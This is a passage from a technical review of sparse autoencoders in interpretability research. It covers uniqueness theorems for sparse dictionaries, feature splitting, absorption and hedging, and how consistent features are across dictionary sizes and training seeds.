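|---|---|---|
| Network A | 8 connections | 4 connections |
| Network B | 4 connections | 8 connections |

Network A's "blue" neuron, for example, depends on two composed features (blue square and blue circle) but only one product feature. Network B's "blue square" neuron depends on one composed feature but two product features. The simplest graph therefore uses the product dictionary for A and the composed one for B. An SAE trained on this layer would get the same data from both networks, and that data could not determine which dictionary to choose.

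Sparsity doesn't always favour composed features. If three colours and three shapes are active at once, there are nine colour–shape pairs but only six separate features, so a well-tuned SAE should learn the colours and shapes separately. One of the post's authors makes this point in the comments, but adds that the network might still be using the pairs.

The privileged axes of a ReLU layer need not be the network's variables either. For example, a network could use a layer of ten ReLU neurons to approximate x² for x between 0 and 10. The neurons could compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1), …, ReLU(x − 9), and the output could add them up with weights 1, 2, 2, …, 2. At x = 3, the activation is (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0) and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The output is exact for whole numbers and slightly too high in between.

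Later layers receive only the weighted sum, so changing the activation to (5, 1, 1, 0, …, 0), whose weighted sum is also 9 (5 + 2 + 2), would make no difference to them. The network uses one direction, (1, 2, 2, …, 2), and is unaffected by changes along the nine at right angles to it. Nothing in the activations marks this direction as special. According to the post, neither an SAE nor principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, is likely to return it. The weights make it easy to find because, as one commenter points out, the gradient of the output with respect to the activation is always a multiple of it.

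The post then considers a harder case, in which a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions, each using ten neurons, and writes the results to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. On average, each neuron takes part in 20 functions. The output matrix maps 40,000 dimensions to 10,000, so it discards at least 30,000, and a researcher can work out which ones. But the 80,000 results still share at most 10,000 dimensions, so the researcher can no longer read one obvious direction for each result from the weights. An SAE trained on the neurons could find many directions that seem interpretable because they respond to a particular subtask, even if the network uses none of them.

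### Replies to the argument

One commenter finds the post suggestive at most. A co-author of the post agrees that it is not a knockdown argument, and says this is why the title does not simply declare the approach doomed. Several commenters think the approach can survive with extra checks. One proposes changing a feature to see whether the output changes as expected, and repeating the analysis on data with shuffled labels or on a network with random weights. If a method finds the same structure there, it has probably not found something the network learned. Such checks could expose the unused curve in the data. They help less with coloured shapes, since removing "blue square" would affect network A's output even though its own variables are blue and square.

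Another commenter doubts that weights are enough, because they may show that a network separates A from B without showing what A and B are. The same weights could also be safe on one kind of problem and unsafe on another. This is a good reason to keep studying activations on real inputs, but it does not conflict with the post, which proposes using weights instead of or alongside activations.

The most fundamental reply is that several levels of description may be useful. On this view, it is valuable to know that a network represents red squares, even if it handles colour and shape separately. A researcher can recover the effect of "red" on a later neuron by adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle". The commenter who argues this thinks the network has no human concepts, so any description translates it into our language, and we can choose the most convenient one.

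One of the post's authors answers that the same defence would work for individual neurons. Neurons represent the activations with no reconstruction error, and every feature of the model is some combination of them. Researchers gave up on neurons because the combinations were hard to find, and finding them from the later computation is "the whole job of a decomposition". The commenter replies that SAE features are still an improvement if people can understand them, though often people may not be able to.

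The choice of description matters more on new inputs. Suppose network A is given a red triangle for the first time. A researcher who knows that the network handles colour separately can predict that its "red" neuron will respond as usual. The composed dictionary describes the four familiar objects perfectly, but it has no feature for red triangles, so it gives no clear prediction.

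## Can sparsity alone make a dictionary unique?

Sparsity may make it possible to recover features from activations without using the weights. The rotation argument in the impossibility theorem works because a cloud of independent Gaussians looks the same from every angle, but sparse data does not. Suppose a layer has two features at right angles, and at most one is active on any input. The activations then form a cross. An activation with the code (1, 0) has one active feature, but after a 45-degree rotation of the axes its code is (0.71, 0.71), which has two. The same happens to every other nonzero point on the cross, so a learner that allows at most one active feature per input can reject the rotated axes.

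Call a code k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that whenever k is smaller than the number of entries, the only invertible matrices that turn every k-sparse code into a k-sparse code are those that reorder and rescale the entries.

The sparsity argument also depends on linearity. Locatello and colleagues allowed the factors to produce the data in any way, whereas dictionary learning assumes that each activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions. Linear ICA already recovers independent sources under that assumption. With sparsity, the features need not be independent and can outnumber the dimensions.

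### A uniqueness theorem

Suppose that every activation is y = Aa, where the m columns of A are the feature directions and a is a k-sparse code, with k less than m. Hillar and Sommer's theorem has two conditions:

1. No two different k-sparse codes give the same activation. This is the spark condition. If m is at least 2k, it means that every set of 2k columns is linearly independent.
2. For every possible set of k features, the data include k + 1 activations that use exactly those features, with strengths drawn at random.

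Let B be any other dictionary with m columns that reproduces all the data exactly using k-sparse codes. With probability one, B is A with its columns reordered and rescaled. An earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) required further conditions on B and its codes.

The proof is short for k = 1. Every activation lies on a line along one column of A, and the spark condition ensures that the m columns lie on m different lines. B must have a column on each of these lines, and it has only m columns, so it has exactly one per line. For k = 2, the activations that use features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, those that use features 1 and 3 lie in another, and the two planes intersect along the direction of feature 1. B must produce the same planes, so its planes intersect along the same lines. The planes can be found from the data because any two activations lie in a plane through the origin,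 but three random ones do so only if they use the same two features.

With 1,000 features and 10 active at a time, the second condition requires about 3 × 10²⁴ activations. Experiments suggest that far fewer are enough in practice. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proves this for dictionaries with as many features as dimensions. If each feature is active at random on a small fraction of inputs, a number of activations proportional to n log n is enough, where n is the number of dimensions. The proof uses each feature's strengths across the whole dataset. Any two features are mostly active on different inputs, so a mixture of them is active on nearly twice as many inputs as either one, which makes the true features the sparsest candidates. But superposition, the main reason for using SAEs, requires more features than dimensions, so the proof doesn't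 cover it.

Real dictionaries also reconstruct activations imperfectly, and nobody knows the right number of features. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that when the noise is small, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to it. Choosing too large a dictionary is a bigger problem. If k is at least 2, every surplus column removes at least one true column from their guarantee, which covers none once the dictionary is twice the true size. They also point out that testing the spark condition is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient way to check it for a dictionary with tens of thousands of features.

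Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that provides some practical evidence that sparse codes are recoverable. The experiment used a random matrix to compress small patches of natural photographs to half their dimensions. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but correlating its codes with the original patches recovered the edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed photographs. A dictionary can therefore have the right codes even if its directions look meaningless.

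### The atomic theory

The theorems so far compare dictionaries with a known size and sparsity. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask whether a dictionary with a different size or sparsity could describe the same activations. They start from a postulate: for every input x, the network's representation is

f(x) = Az(x),

where A has M columns of length 1, and z(x) has no negative entries and at most K positive ones. They call K the description length. A must also satisfy ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every 2K-sparse vector v and some fixed γ > 0, which is a stronger form of the spark condition. Rival dictionaries must meet the same requirements with their own size m and description length k.

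The features must also be "K-rich". For any K features, their strengths on the inputs where no other features are active must not all fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. For K = 1, one input per feature is enough. For K = 2, every pair of features must occur together in infinitely many different proportions. No finite set of inputs is K-rich when K is 2 or more, so the condition is an idealisation in those cases. A more serious problem is that some features exclude each other. For example, an object cannot be both red all over and blue all over.

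Peng and colleagues call a rival dictionary efficient if any one of these holds:

- it has the same size and description length as the atomic dictionary (m = M and k = K);
- it has a smaller description length (k < K);
- it is smaller and has less than twice the description length (m < M and k < 2K).

By Theorem 1, an efficient dictionary that describes f exactly must be the atomic dictionary, up to the order of its features. Therefore, no exact dictionary has a smaller description length, and an exact dictionary with fewer features must sometimes use at least 2K of them at once.

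For example, suppose the activations lie along three directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), with one feature active at a time. We can drop the diagonal from the dictionary and still describe every activation exactly, but diagonal activations then need two features instead of one.

The proof for smaller dictionaries goes as follows:

1. Richness ensures that, for any K atomic directions, some k directions of the rival dictionary are enough to build everything they span.
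2. Link each atomic direction to the rival directions needed to build it. Any group of up to 2K atomic directions is linearly independent, so it has links to at least as many rival directions.
3. If k < 2K, any group of up to K atomic directions has links to at most 2K − 1 rival directions.
4. A new variant of Hall's marriage theorem, a classic result about pairing, shows that these two facts are enough to pair every atomic direction with a different rival. The rival dictionary therefore has at least M features.

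For larger reductions in size, Peng and colleagues prove another bound that holds for almost every choice of directions. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% fewer features would need at least 309 features active at once on some inputs, however small K is. They verify their theoretical results in Lean.

Theorem 1 doesn't cover larger dictionaries with a description length of K or more. This gap matters for SAEs because researchers don't know M and often increase the dictionary size to find more features.

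### Correlated features

Correlation does not by itself violate the classical conditions, which require every combination to occur but not equally often. The difficulty comes when some combinations never occur. Suppose "dog" is active only when "pet" is also active. Peng and colleagues use the identity

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁),

where a₁ and a₂ are the directions for "pet" and "dog". For any λ ≥ 0, both versions have the same features active on the same inputs, so sparsity cannot determine the direction for "dog". It gets worse if both strengths are always 1 on pictures of dogs. Setting λ = −1 then removes "pet" from the code and turns "dog" into a combined "pet dog" direction, with one active feature instead of two.

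*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the usual training loss builds in this preference. Ignoring the limits of the encoder, the paper derives a condition for a dictionary to be a local optimum, whatever the data. The condition involves each pair of directions and how much the other features vary while a given feature is off. It implies that no feature in an optimal dictionary is active only when another one is. A dictionary will therefore split "pet" into "pet dog" and "pet cat" even if the network has a general "pet" variable, so the lack of a "pet" feature is not evidence that the network lacks the variable. With a wide enough dictionary, the splitting continues until each direction in which data occurs has its own feature.

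Dictionaries that are too small can fail in a different way, by mixing correlated features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single feature on data with two true features at right angles. When the second was active only alongside the first, the SAE learned a mixture of the two, because this reduced the average reconstruction error. When the features tended to exclude each other, it learned the first minus some of the second. SAEs with room for both learned the correct features when the two were merely correlated.

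Researchers tested for hedging in the language model Gemma-2-2b by adding 64 features to trained SAEs, continuing training, and measuring how far the old directions moved along the new ones compared with random directions. The movement was much greater in small SAEs, but it stayed above the random level even in SAEs with 65,536 features. This suggests that the old features had contained parts of missing ones, though the test cannot show what the true features were.

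### The wrong sparsity level

The theorems also assume k is known, but the person training an SAE has to choose it. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 features at right angles in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. An SAE with an L0 of 18 learned many of them correctly but mixed others, and one with an L0 of 5 got every feature wrong.

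The SAE with an L0 of 5 also had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the true dictionary restricted to the same L0. When a learner may use only five features to describe eleven, it can lower its error by having each one represent parts of several. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and by this measure the true dictionary would score worse than the SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low, so training would move away from it even if it started there.

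One proposed way to choose L0 without labels is to measure the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions. Mixed features share components, which tends to make their directions more alike. In the artificial data, the measure was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the features were best at detecting labelled concepts at around that same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. However, the curve for one Gemma layer was almost flat over a wide range, so the measure is better at ruling out very low values than at finding the right one. It also favours directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, as those of the artificial features were by design.

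### Similar directions

A network may represent related concepts with similar directions, and the more similar the directions are, the harder it is to tell which of them are active. Donoho and Elad (2003) measure this similarity with the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. They prove that if a code has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active features, any other code that gives the same activation has more active features. With μ = 0.1, this guarantees that a code with up to five active features is the unique sparsest one.

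This is a worst-case guarantee, and random directions do much better. Hillar and Sommer note that such directions satisfy the spark condition with near certainty once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times k log(m/k). But we have no particular reason to expect the directions for "dog" and "wolf" to be random with respect to each other.

### Encoders that miss the sparse code

Even if a unique sparse code exists, an SAE has to find it with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear step. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified SAE without offsets or an activity penalty, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. They prove that when the superposed directions form opposite pairs or polygons, a dictionary of the true directions minimises the reconstruction loss, but two of their examples show that the SAE can still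 assign the wrong strengths to those directions.

| True directions | True strengths | SAE's strengths | Sparsest exact code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on its own, two opposite | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
| Three at 120 degrees | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0 |

In the example with the opposite pair, the strongest feature shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2 and another disappears. A better encoder would not help, because the SAE has already found the sparsest code that reproduces the activation exactly, and the true code is less sparse. In the example with three directions at 120 degrees, a sparse exact code exists, but the encoder misses it. Dorrell notes that sparse-coding algorithms can find it.

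Cui and colleagues also prove a positive result. As the probability that each feature is inactive approaches 1, the SAE recovers the true features exactly, provided that no two directions have a positive dot product. If the dictionary also has the true size, this solution is unique up to order. Recovery works because almost every nonzero input then has only one active feature. Even a high inactivity rate can fall far short of this condition. In an SAE with 32,768 features and an L0 of 200, the average feature is inactive on 99.4% of inputs, but a typical input still has 200 active features. Real SAEs have offsets and separate encoder weights, so they may do better than the simplified model.

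### Clusters and curves

The activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that each SAE design can then find only the concepts whose shape suits its encoder. They derive this from the region of activation space where each feature is active. The table includes their own design, SpaDE, which compares an activation with learned points instead of directions. JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that also sets small positive values to zero.

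| Design | Where a feature is active | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | In a group of pyramid-shaped regions | Concepts differ in angle and have equal dimension |
| SpaDE | Near its learned point | Distance separates the concepts |

To test this, they trained all four designs on artificial clusters, each standing for a concept. They scored features by F1, which combines the share of a cluster's members that a feature detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but no more than 0.5 on one surrounded by others. SpaDE scored 1 on both. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's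 variance only if k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

Hindupur and colleagues compare their conclusion to Locatello and colleagues' because in both cases the method's assumptions have to match the data. Their clusters are mutually exclusive and suit SpaDE particularly well, so the scores are not evidence that it is the best design for language models. They do show that two standard SAEs can decompose the same activations differently because of their designs alone.

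The rotation problem returns when activations lie on a curve. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week around a circle. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle in a plane, and a dictionary has four features, pointing up, down, left and right. Every activation then needs at most two features. Rotating all four by any angle changes neither this limit nor the average activity penalty, so we can't use sparsity to choose between the original and rotated sets. Peng and colleagues reply that correlated atomic features can produce curved structure, and they find small sets of SAE features that trace out dates and colours. Their explanation is possible, but the circle alone would not identify the features.

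### The sparsest description and the network's own variables

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 does not prove that atomic features exist. They test the theory by checking whether dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different data, contain the same features. But even if atomic features exist, they may not be the network's internal variables.

In the coloured-shapes example, if colour and shape have fixed strengths, the layer has only four possible activations, one for each kind of object. "Blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle" then meet every condition of Theorem 1, with M = 4 and K = 1, so they are the atomic features. Blue, red, square and circle also form an exact dictionary of size four, but its description length is two, so it is not efficient. The theorem depends only on the activations, so this holds whatever the next layer uses. If the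 strengths of colour and shape varied independently, the four combined features could no longer describe the activations exactly, and the sparsest description might change, even if the next layer's weights stayed the same.

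## Do the features stay the same when the dictionary grows?

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, whereas a network's internal variables are fixed once its training ends. If an SAE finds those variables, a larger dictionary should keep the features of a smaller one and add those that the smaller one could not fit. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features do not break down into simpler ones). Comparing dictionaries of different sizes tests for such a set without requiring a list of the true variables.

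### Feature splitting

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer language model. One of their examples is base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 512 features had one base64 feature, which was active throughout such strings. The dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more. They named this pattern "feature splitting".

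The finer features reflected real differences in the model's predictions. The model reads text in pieces called tokens, and neighbouring digits normally share a token, so one digit token is unlikely to follow another. The digit feature therefore gave much less weight to digits in the next token than the letter feature did.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of features. On this view, the true features are very specific, the network stores related ones in similar directions, and a small dictionary covers each cluster with one broad feature. But they also found that features could merge as well as split when the dictionary grew, so growth did more than refine them.

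*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise on Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Other features, such as a group about earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

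Whether a concept had its own feature depended strongly on how often it appeared in text. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once its frequency exceeded roughly one divided by the number of features in use. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion features in use. If that trend holds, it is unclear how large a dictionary would have to be to include every concept. But a concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues suggest that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

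### Feature absorption

Sometimes a general feature remains in the larger dictionary but is inactive on some examples it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a feature that is active on most words starting with S but inactive on "short", which has its own feature. They named this effect "feature absorption".

Training favours absorption for the same reason it favours a "blue square" feature. One combined feature can produce the activation for "short" with a smaller activity penalty than two separate features. Training therefore puts the S direction into the "short" feature and switches the general feature off for that word.

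Chanin and colleagues found this example in an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on Gemma-2-2b. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for S, but it activated so strongly that it contributed about as much of that direction as the main S feature normally did. Ablating it greatly reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the S direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

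They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. But matching the dictionary's size to the number of true features doesn't necessarily prevent it. In artificial data with four true features, an SAE with four features recovered all of them when they were independent. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

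Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case. Shi and colleagues caution that the proof compares dictionaries within one narrow family, so it does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. Dorrell's optimality condition, from *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, applies much more widely. In Dorrell's analysis, absorption is a kind of splitting in which the general feature becomes another specific category, "none of the others".

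In a model trained on children's stories, absorption develops as the dictionary grows. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for female words in a dictionary of 300, active on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature was inactive on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features. Someone with only the larger dictionary might wrongly conclude that the model does not treat Lily as a female name.

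### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues wanted to know how much of a larger dictionary is new and how much replaces something the smaller one already had. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the size each time from 768 to 98,304 features. They also used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

Their method, SAE stitching, works because an SAE's output is the sum of its features' contributions plus an offset, so a researcher can add one feature from a large SAE to a small one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature has added information that the small SAE lacked. If the error rises, the small SAE probably had that information already, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

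It would take too long to test every combination, so Leask and colleagues sorted the features by cosine similarity. They called a feature in the larger GPT-2 SAE novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7, and a reconstruction feature otherwise. For Gemma, a threshold of 0.4 worked better. They then turned the smaller SAE into the larger one in two steps:

1. Add the novel features one at a time. This lowers the error but increases L0.
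2. Link each reconstruction feature to the similar features in the smaller SAE, and swap each linked group for its counterpart. This usually lowers L0, because the larger SAE represents much the same information with fewer active features.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. Adding them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half the difference in error between the two. One novel feature, for the phrase "make sure", had a similarity of only about 0.3 to its closest counterparts. The smaller SAE's reconstructions were especially poor where this feature was active. Differences between training runs are unlikely to explain so many novel features, since 94% of features had a counterpart when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size.

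The novel features show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, which would be unsurprising even if a canonical set existed. The reconstruction features are harder to reconcile with a canonical set, because the larger dictionary has replaced features that should have stayed the same. Some of them resembled several features of the smaller SAE at once, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined those features, as in the "blue square" example.

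### Breaking features into parts

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of a first SAE, instead of on the network's activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 directions in a large GPT-2 SAE. For example, it split the direction for "Einstein" into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

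The parts were often meaningful. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The meta-SAE's directions also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced them with the closest ones from that SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. Features in the large dictionary are therefore partly combinations of features in a small one.

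The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the remainder may include something specific to Einstein. Even a perfect decomposition would not show that the network lacks a separate Einstein variable. Bricken and colleagues point out that related features tend to call for similar predictions, so it is useful for the network to store them in similar directions. If "Einstein" shares components with "scientist" for this reason, a meta-SAE will find those components whether or not the network also has a separate Einstein variable.

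Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical features exist.

### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg draw a more optimistic conclusion from the atomic theory. Their uniqueness theorem concerned dictionaries that describe the activations exactly. Their Theorem 2, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small to do this and only approximate the activations. It predicts that as a dictionary grows, it recovers more of the atomic features, starting with the most common.

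Let pᵢ be the probability that atomic feature i is active, and number the features from the most common to the rarest. For a dictionary of size m, define the tail

T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M,

which is the average number of active atomic features that are too rare to be among the top m. The theorem guarantees that the dictionary recovers every feature for which pᵢ ≥ C·T(m), where C is a constant. Recovery means that some dictionary feature has nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same inputs.

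This is roughly because a dictionary made up of the m most common atomic features makes errors only when rarer ones are active, so its average error is at most proportional to T(m). A dictionary close to the optimum cannot have a much larger average error, so it cannot badly misrepresent a feature whose frequency is far above T(m).

The theorem requires the dictionary to allow as many active features per input as the atomic dictionary does, with an error within a constant factor of the best possible. It also requires that no atomic feature almost always occurs with another one, and that the strengths vary over their whole range. Even then, the guarantee can be weak. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number of recovered features grows as √m, so a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much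 larger share than the theorem guarantees.

A further theorem allows hierarchies such as "pet", "dog" and "cat". It guarantees that a large enough dictionary has a feature that is active whenever "pet" is, and others that match "dog" and "cat". This is compatible with Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary never has one feature that is active only when another is, because the two results assume different losses. Dorrell's loss includes a penalty on activity, which always favors merging. Peng and colleagues set a hard limit on the number of active features and do not penalize activity below it, so a dictionary with enough room gains nothing by merging "pet" into "dog".

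### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts, and raised k from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the largest two.

They first predicted that many features of a small SAE would have a match in every larger one. Two features counted as matching if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, and each feature could have only one partner. In the SAE with 4,096 features, about 70% of features had a match in all five larger SAEs. The table shows how this share changed with size and when the researchers retrained the smaller SAE with k = 128.

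| Features in the smaller SAE | Gemini, original k | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron, original k | Nemotron, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 43% | 51% | 41% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 59% | 69% | 64% |
| 32,768 | 49% | 39% | 39% | 42% |

The 70% figure is the highest of the three sizes. At 32,768 features, fewer than half had lasting matches, even though there were only two larger SAEs to compare them with. Size is only part of the reason, since just 55% of the Gemini features matched those of another SAE of this size trained from a different seed. Common features were more likely to last than rare ones, as the theory predicts. The theorem also assumes the same limit on active features at every size. Only the k = 128 results in the last row meet this condition, because the larger SAEs kept their original k, which was already 128 for the two above 32,768 features. Changing k to 128 lowered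 the share of features with lasting matches for Gemini and raised it slightly for Nemotron.

The next prediction was that SAEs trained on different texts would share features. Across five selections of training data, between 26% and 59% of features matched from one selection to another. At most 15% of PCA directions matched on the same selections. SAE features therefore depend much less on the data than principal components do, though in many pairs of selections most SAE features had no match.

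The last prediction was that a general feature lost through splitting would return in a large enough SAE. Peng and colleagues looked for single features that detected known categories: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological groups of species. On average, features in the two largest SAEs were best at detecting both general and specific categories. The feature for words starting with "a" disappeared and then came back. The table shows how often the feature closest to "a" was active on words for three of the possible beginnings.

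| Features in the SAE | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 features, the SAE had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which included part of the "a" direction. At 131,072, it had nearly pure directions for all four. Peng and colleagues compare the mixed features to molecules, which split into atoms when the dictionary is large enough.

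But k also rose from 32 to 128 between these two sizes. When the researchers used k = 128 throughout, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active features. If so, the return of "a" is better evidence about the effect of sparsity than about the effect of dictionary size.

### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers counted different things. Suppose a dictionary of 1,000 features grows to 2,000, and 700 of the original features have one-to-one matches in the larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues would correctly report that 70% of the smaller dictionary survived. If no other feature in the larger dictionary resembles anything in the smaller one, Leask and colleagues would report, also correctly, that 65% of the larger dictionary is novel.

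Matching by direction can also hide absorption. In the SAE with 2,048 features, the direction closest to "a" was about 0.92 times the "a" direction of the largest SAE, plus a little of "ah". The largest SAE's directions for letter prefixes are almost at right angles to each other, so the two "a" directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.92. They easily count as a match, even though the smaller SAE's feature was inactive on most "ab" words. Matching features by the inputs that activate them is a better check. For Gemini at 4,096 features, it lowers the share of lasting features from 73% to 60%.

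The sparsity levels differed too. The average L0 of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs stayed between 35 and 44 while the dictionary grew 128-fold. If Peng and colleagues are right that an SAE combines features when its L0 is too low, the low L0 could explain the "Einstein" feature. Repeating the meta-SAE experiment at a higher L0 would test this.

The choice of network may matter even more. Leask and colleagues studied activations inside language models, which later layers use. Peng and colleagues studied embeddings, which are a model's final output. No later layer uses them, so a stable feature there is not an internal variable in the sense that matters here. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on the residual stream next.

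The two teams describe mixtures in opposite directions. Leask and colleagues wrote features of a large SAE as combinations of simpler features like those of a small one. Peng and colleagues wrote features of small SAEs as combinations of features from their largest SAE, whose features they treated as stand-ins for the atoms. For example, one small SAE's "transform" feature mixed the Transformers film franchise, electrical transformers and mathematical transformations. Both kinds of mixture can exist in the same network, and we can't tell which dictionary is more basic just because one can be written in terms of the other.

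Together, the experiments suggest that SAEs of different sizes share a substantial set of features. The evidence for a complete canonical set is much weaker, because the other features depend on the dictionary's size, its sparsity and the training data.

### Nested dictionaries

If every size gives a different level of detail, one might train several sizes together. Bussmann and colleagues do this with Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. They put the features in order and minimise the sum of several reconstruction errors,

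‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ₅‖²,

where ĥ₁ uses only the first 2,048 features, ĥ₂ the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. A further term brings unused features back into use.

Suppose the "starts with S" feature is among the first 2,048 features and the "short" feature comes later. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the word "short" without the "short" feature. Absorption, which would switch off "starts with S" for that word, would now increase the error.

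On Gemma-2-2b, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a comparable ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE spread each first letter over about three features, while the Matryoshka SAE used one. The Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and it took about 50% longer to train.

Researchers who use nested dictionaries still have to choose a level of detail, because the sizes of the inner dictionaries affect how general their features are. The inner dictionaries are also small enough to cause hedging, where a dictionary with too few features mixes correlated ones together. Chanin and colleagues show that, in the encoder, hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general one, while absorption subtracts it. They made the two effects nearly cancel in artificial data by adjusting the weight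 on each nested dictionary's error, and a suitable weighting improved several scores on Gemma. But the right weighting depends on the data, and it is hard to tell when the effects have cancelled if the true features are unknown.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training still does not guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), nested training also does not determine which specific features belong to which general ones.

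A Matryoshka SAE still learns from activations alone. It favours general features because they help a small dictionary reconstruct those activations, whether or not later layers use the features. It would therefore learn the same nested dictionary for networks A and B in the coloured-shapes example, even though their later layers use different variables.

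## Do dictionaries trained from different seeds find the same features?

A larger dictionary can represent more detail, so some differences between a small SAE and a large one are unavoidable. Comparing SAEs trained from different seeds, with the same network, data, dictionary size and sparsity, removes this complication. The network's internal variables cannot depend on an SAE's seed.

If runs with different seeds disagree, the network, the data and the training method together do not determine the features. A single best dictionary might still exist, with each run reaching a different, worse solution, but a researcher who has only the runs can't tell which features are in the best one. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the runs share any bias in the method, such as the bias towards "blue square".

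### Matching one dictionary to another

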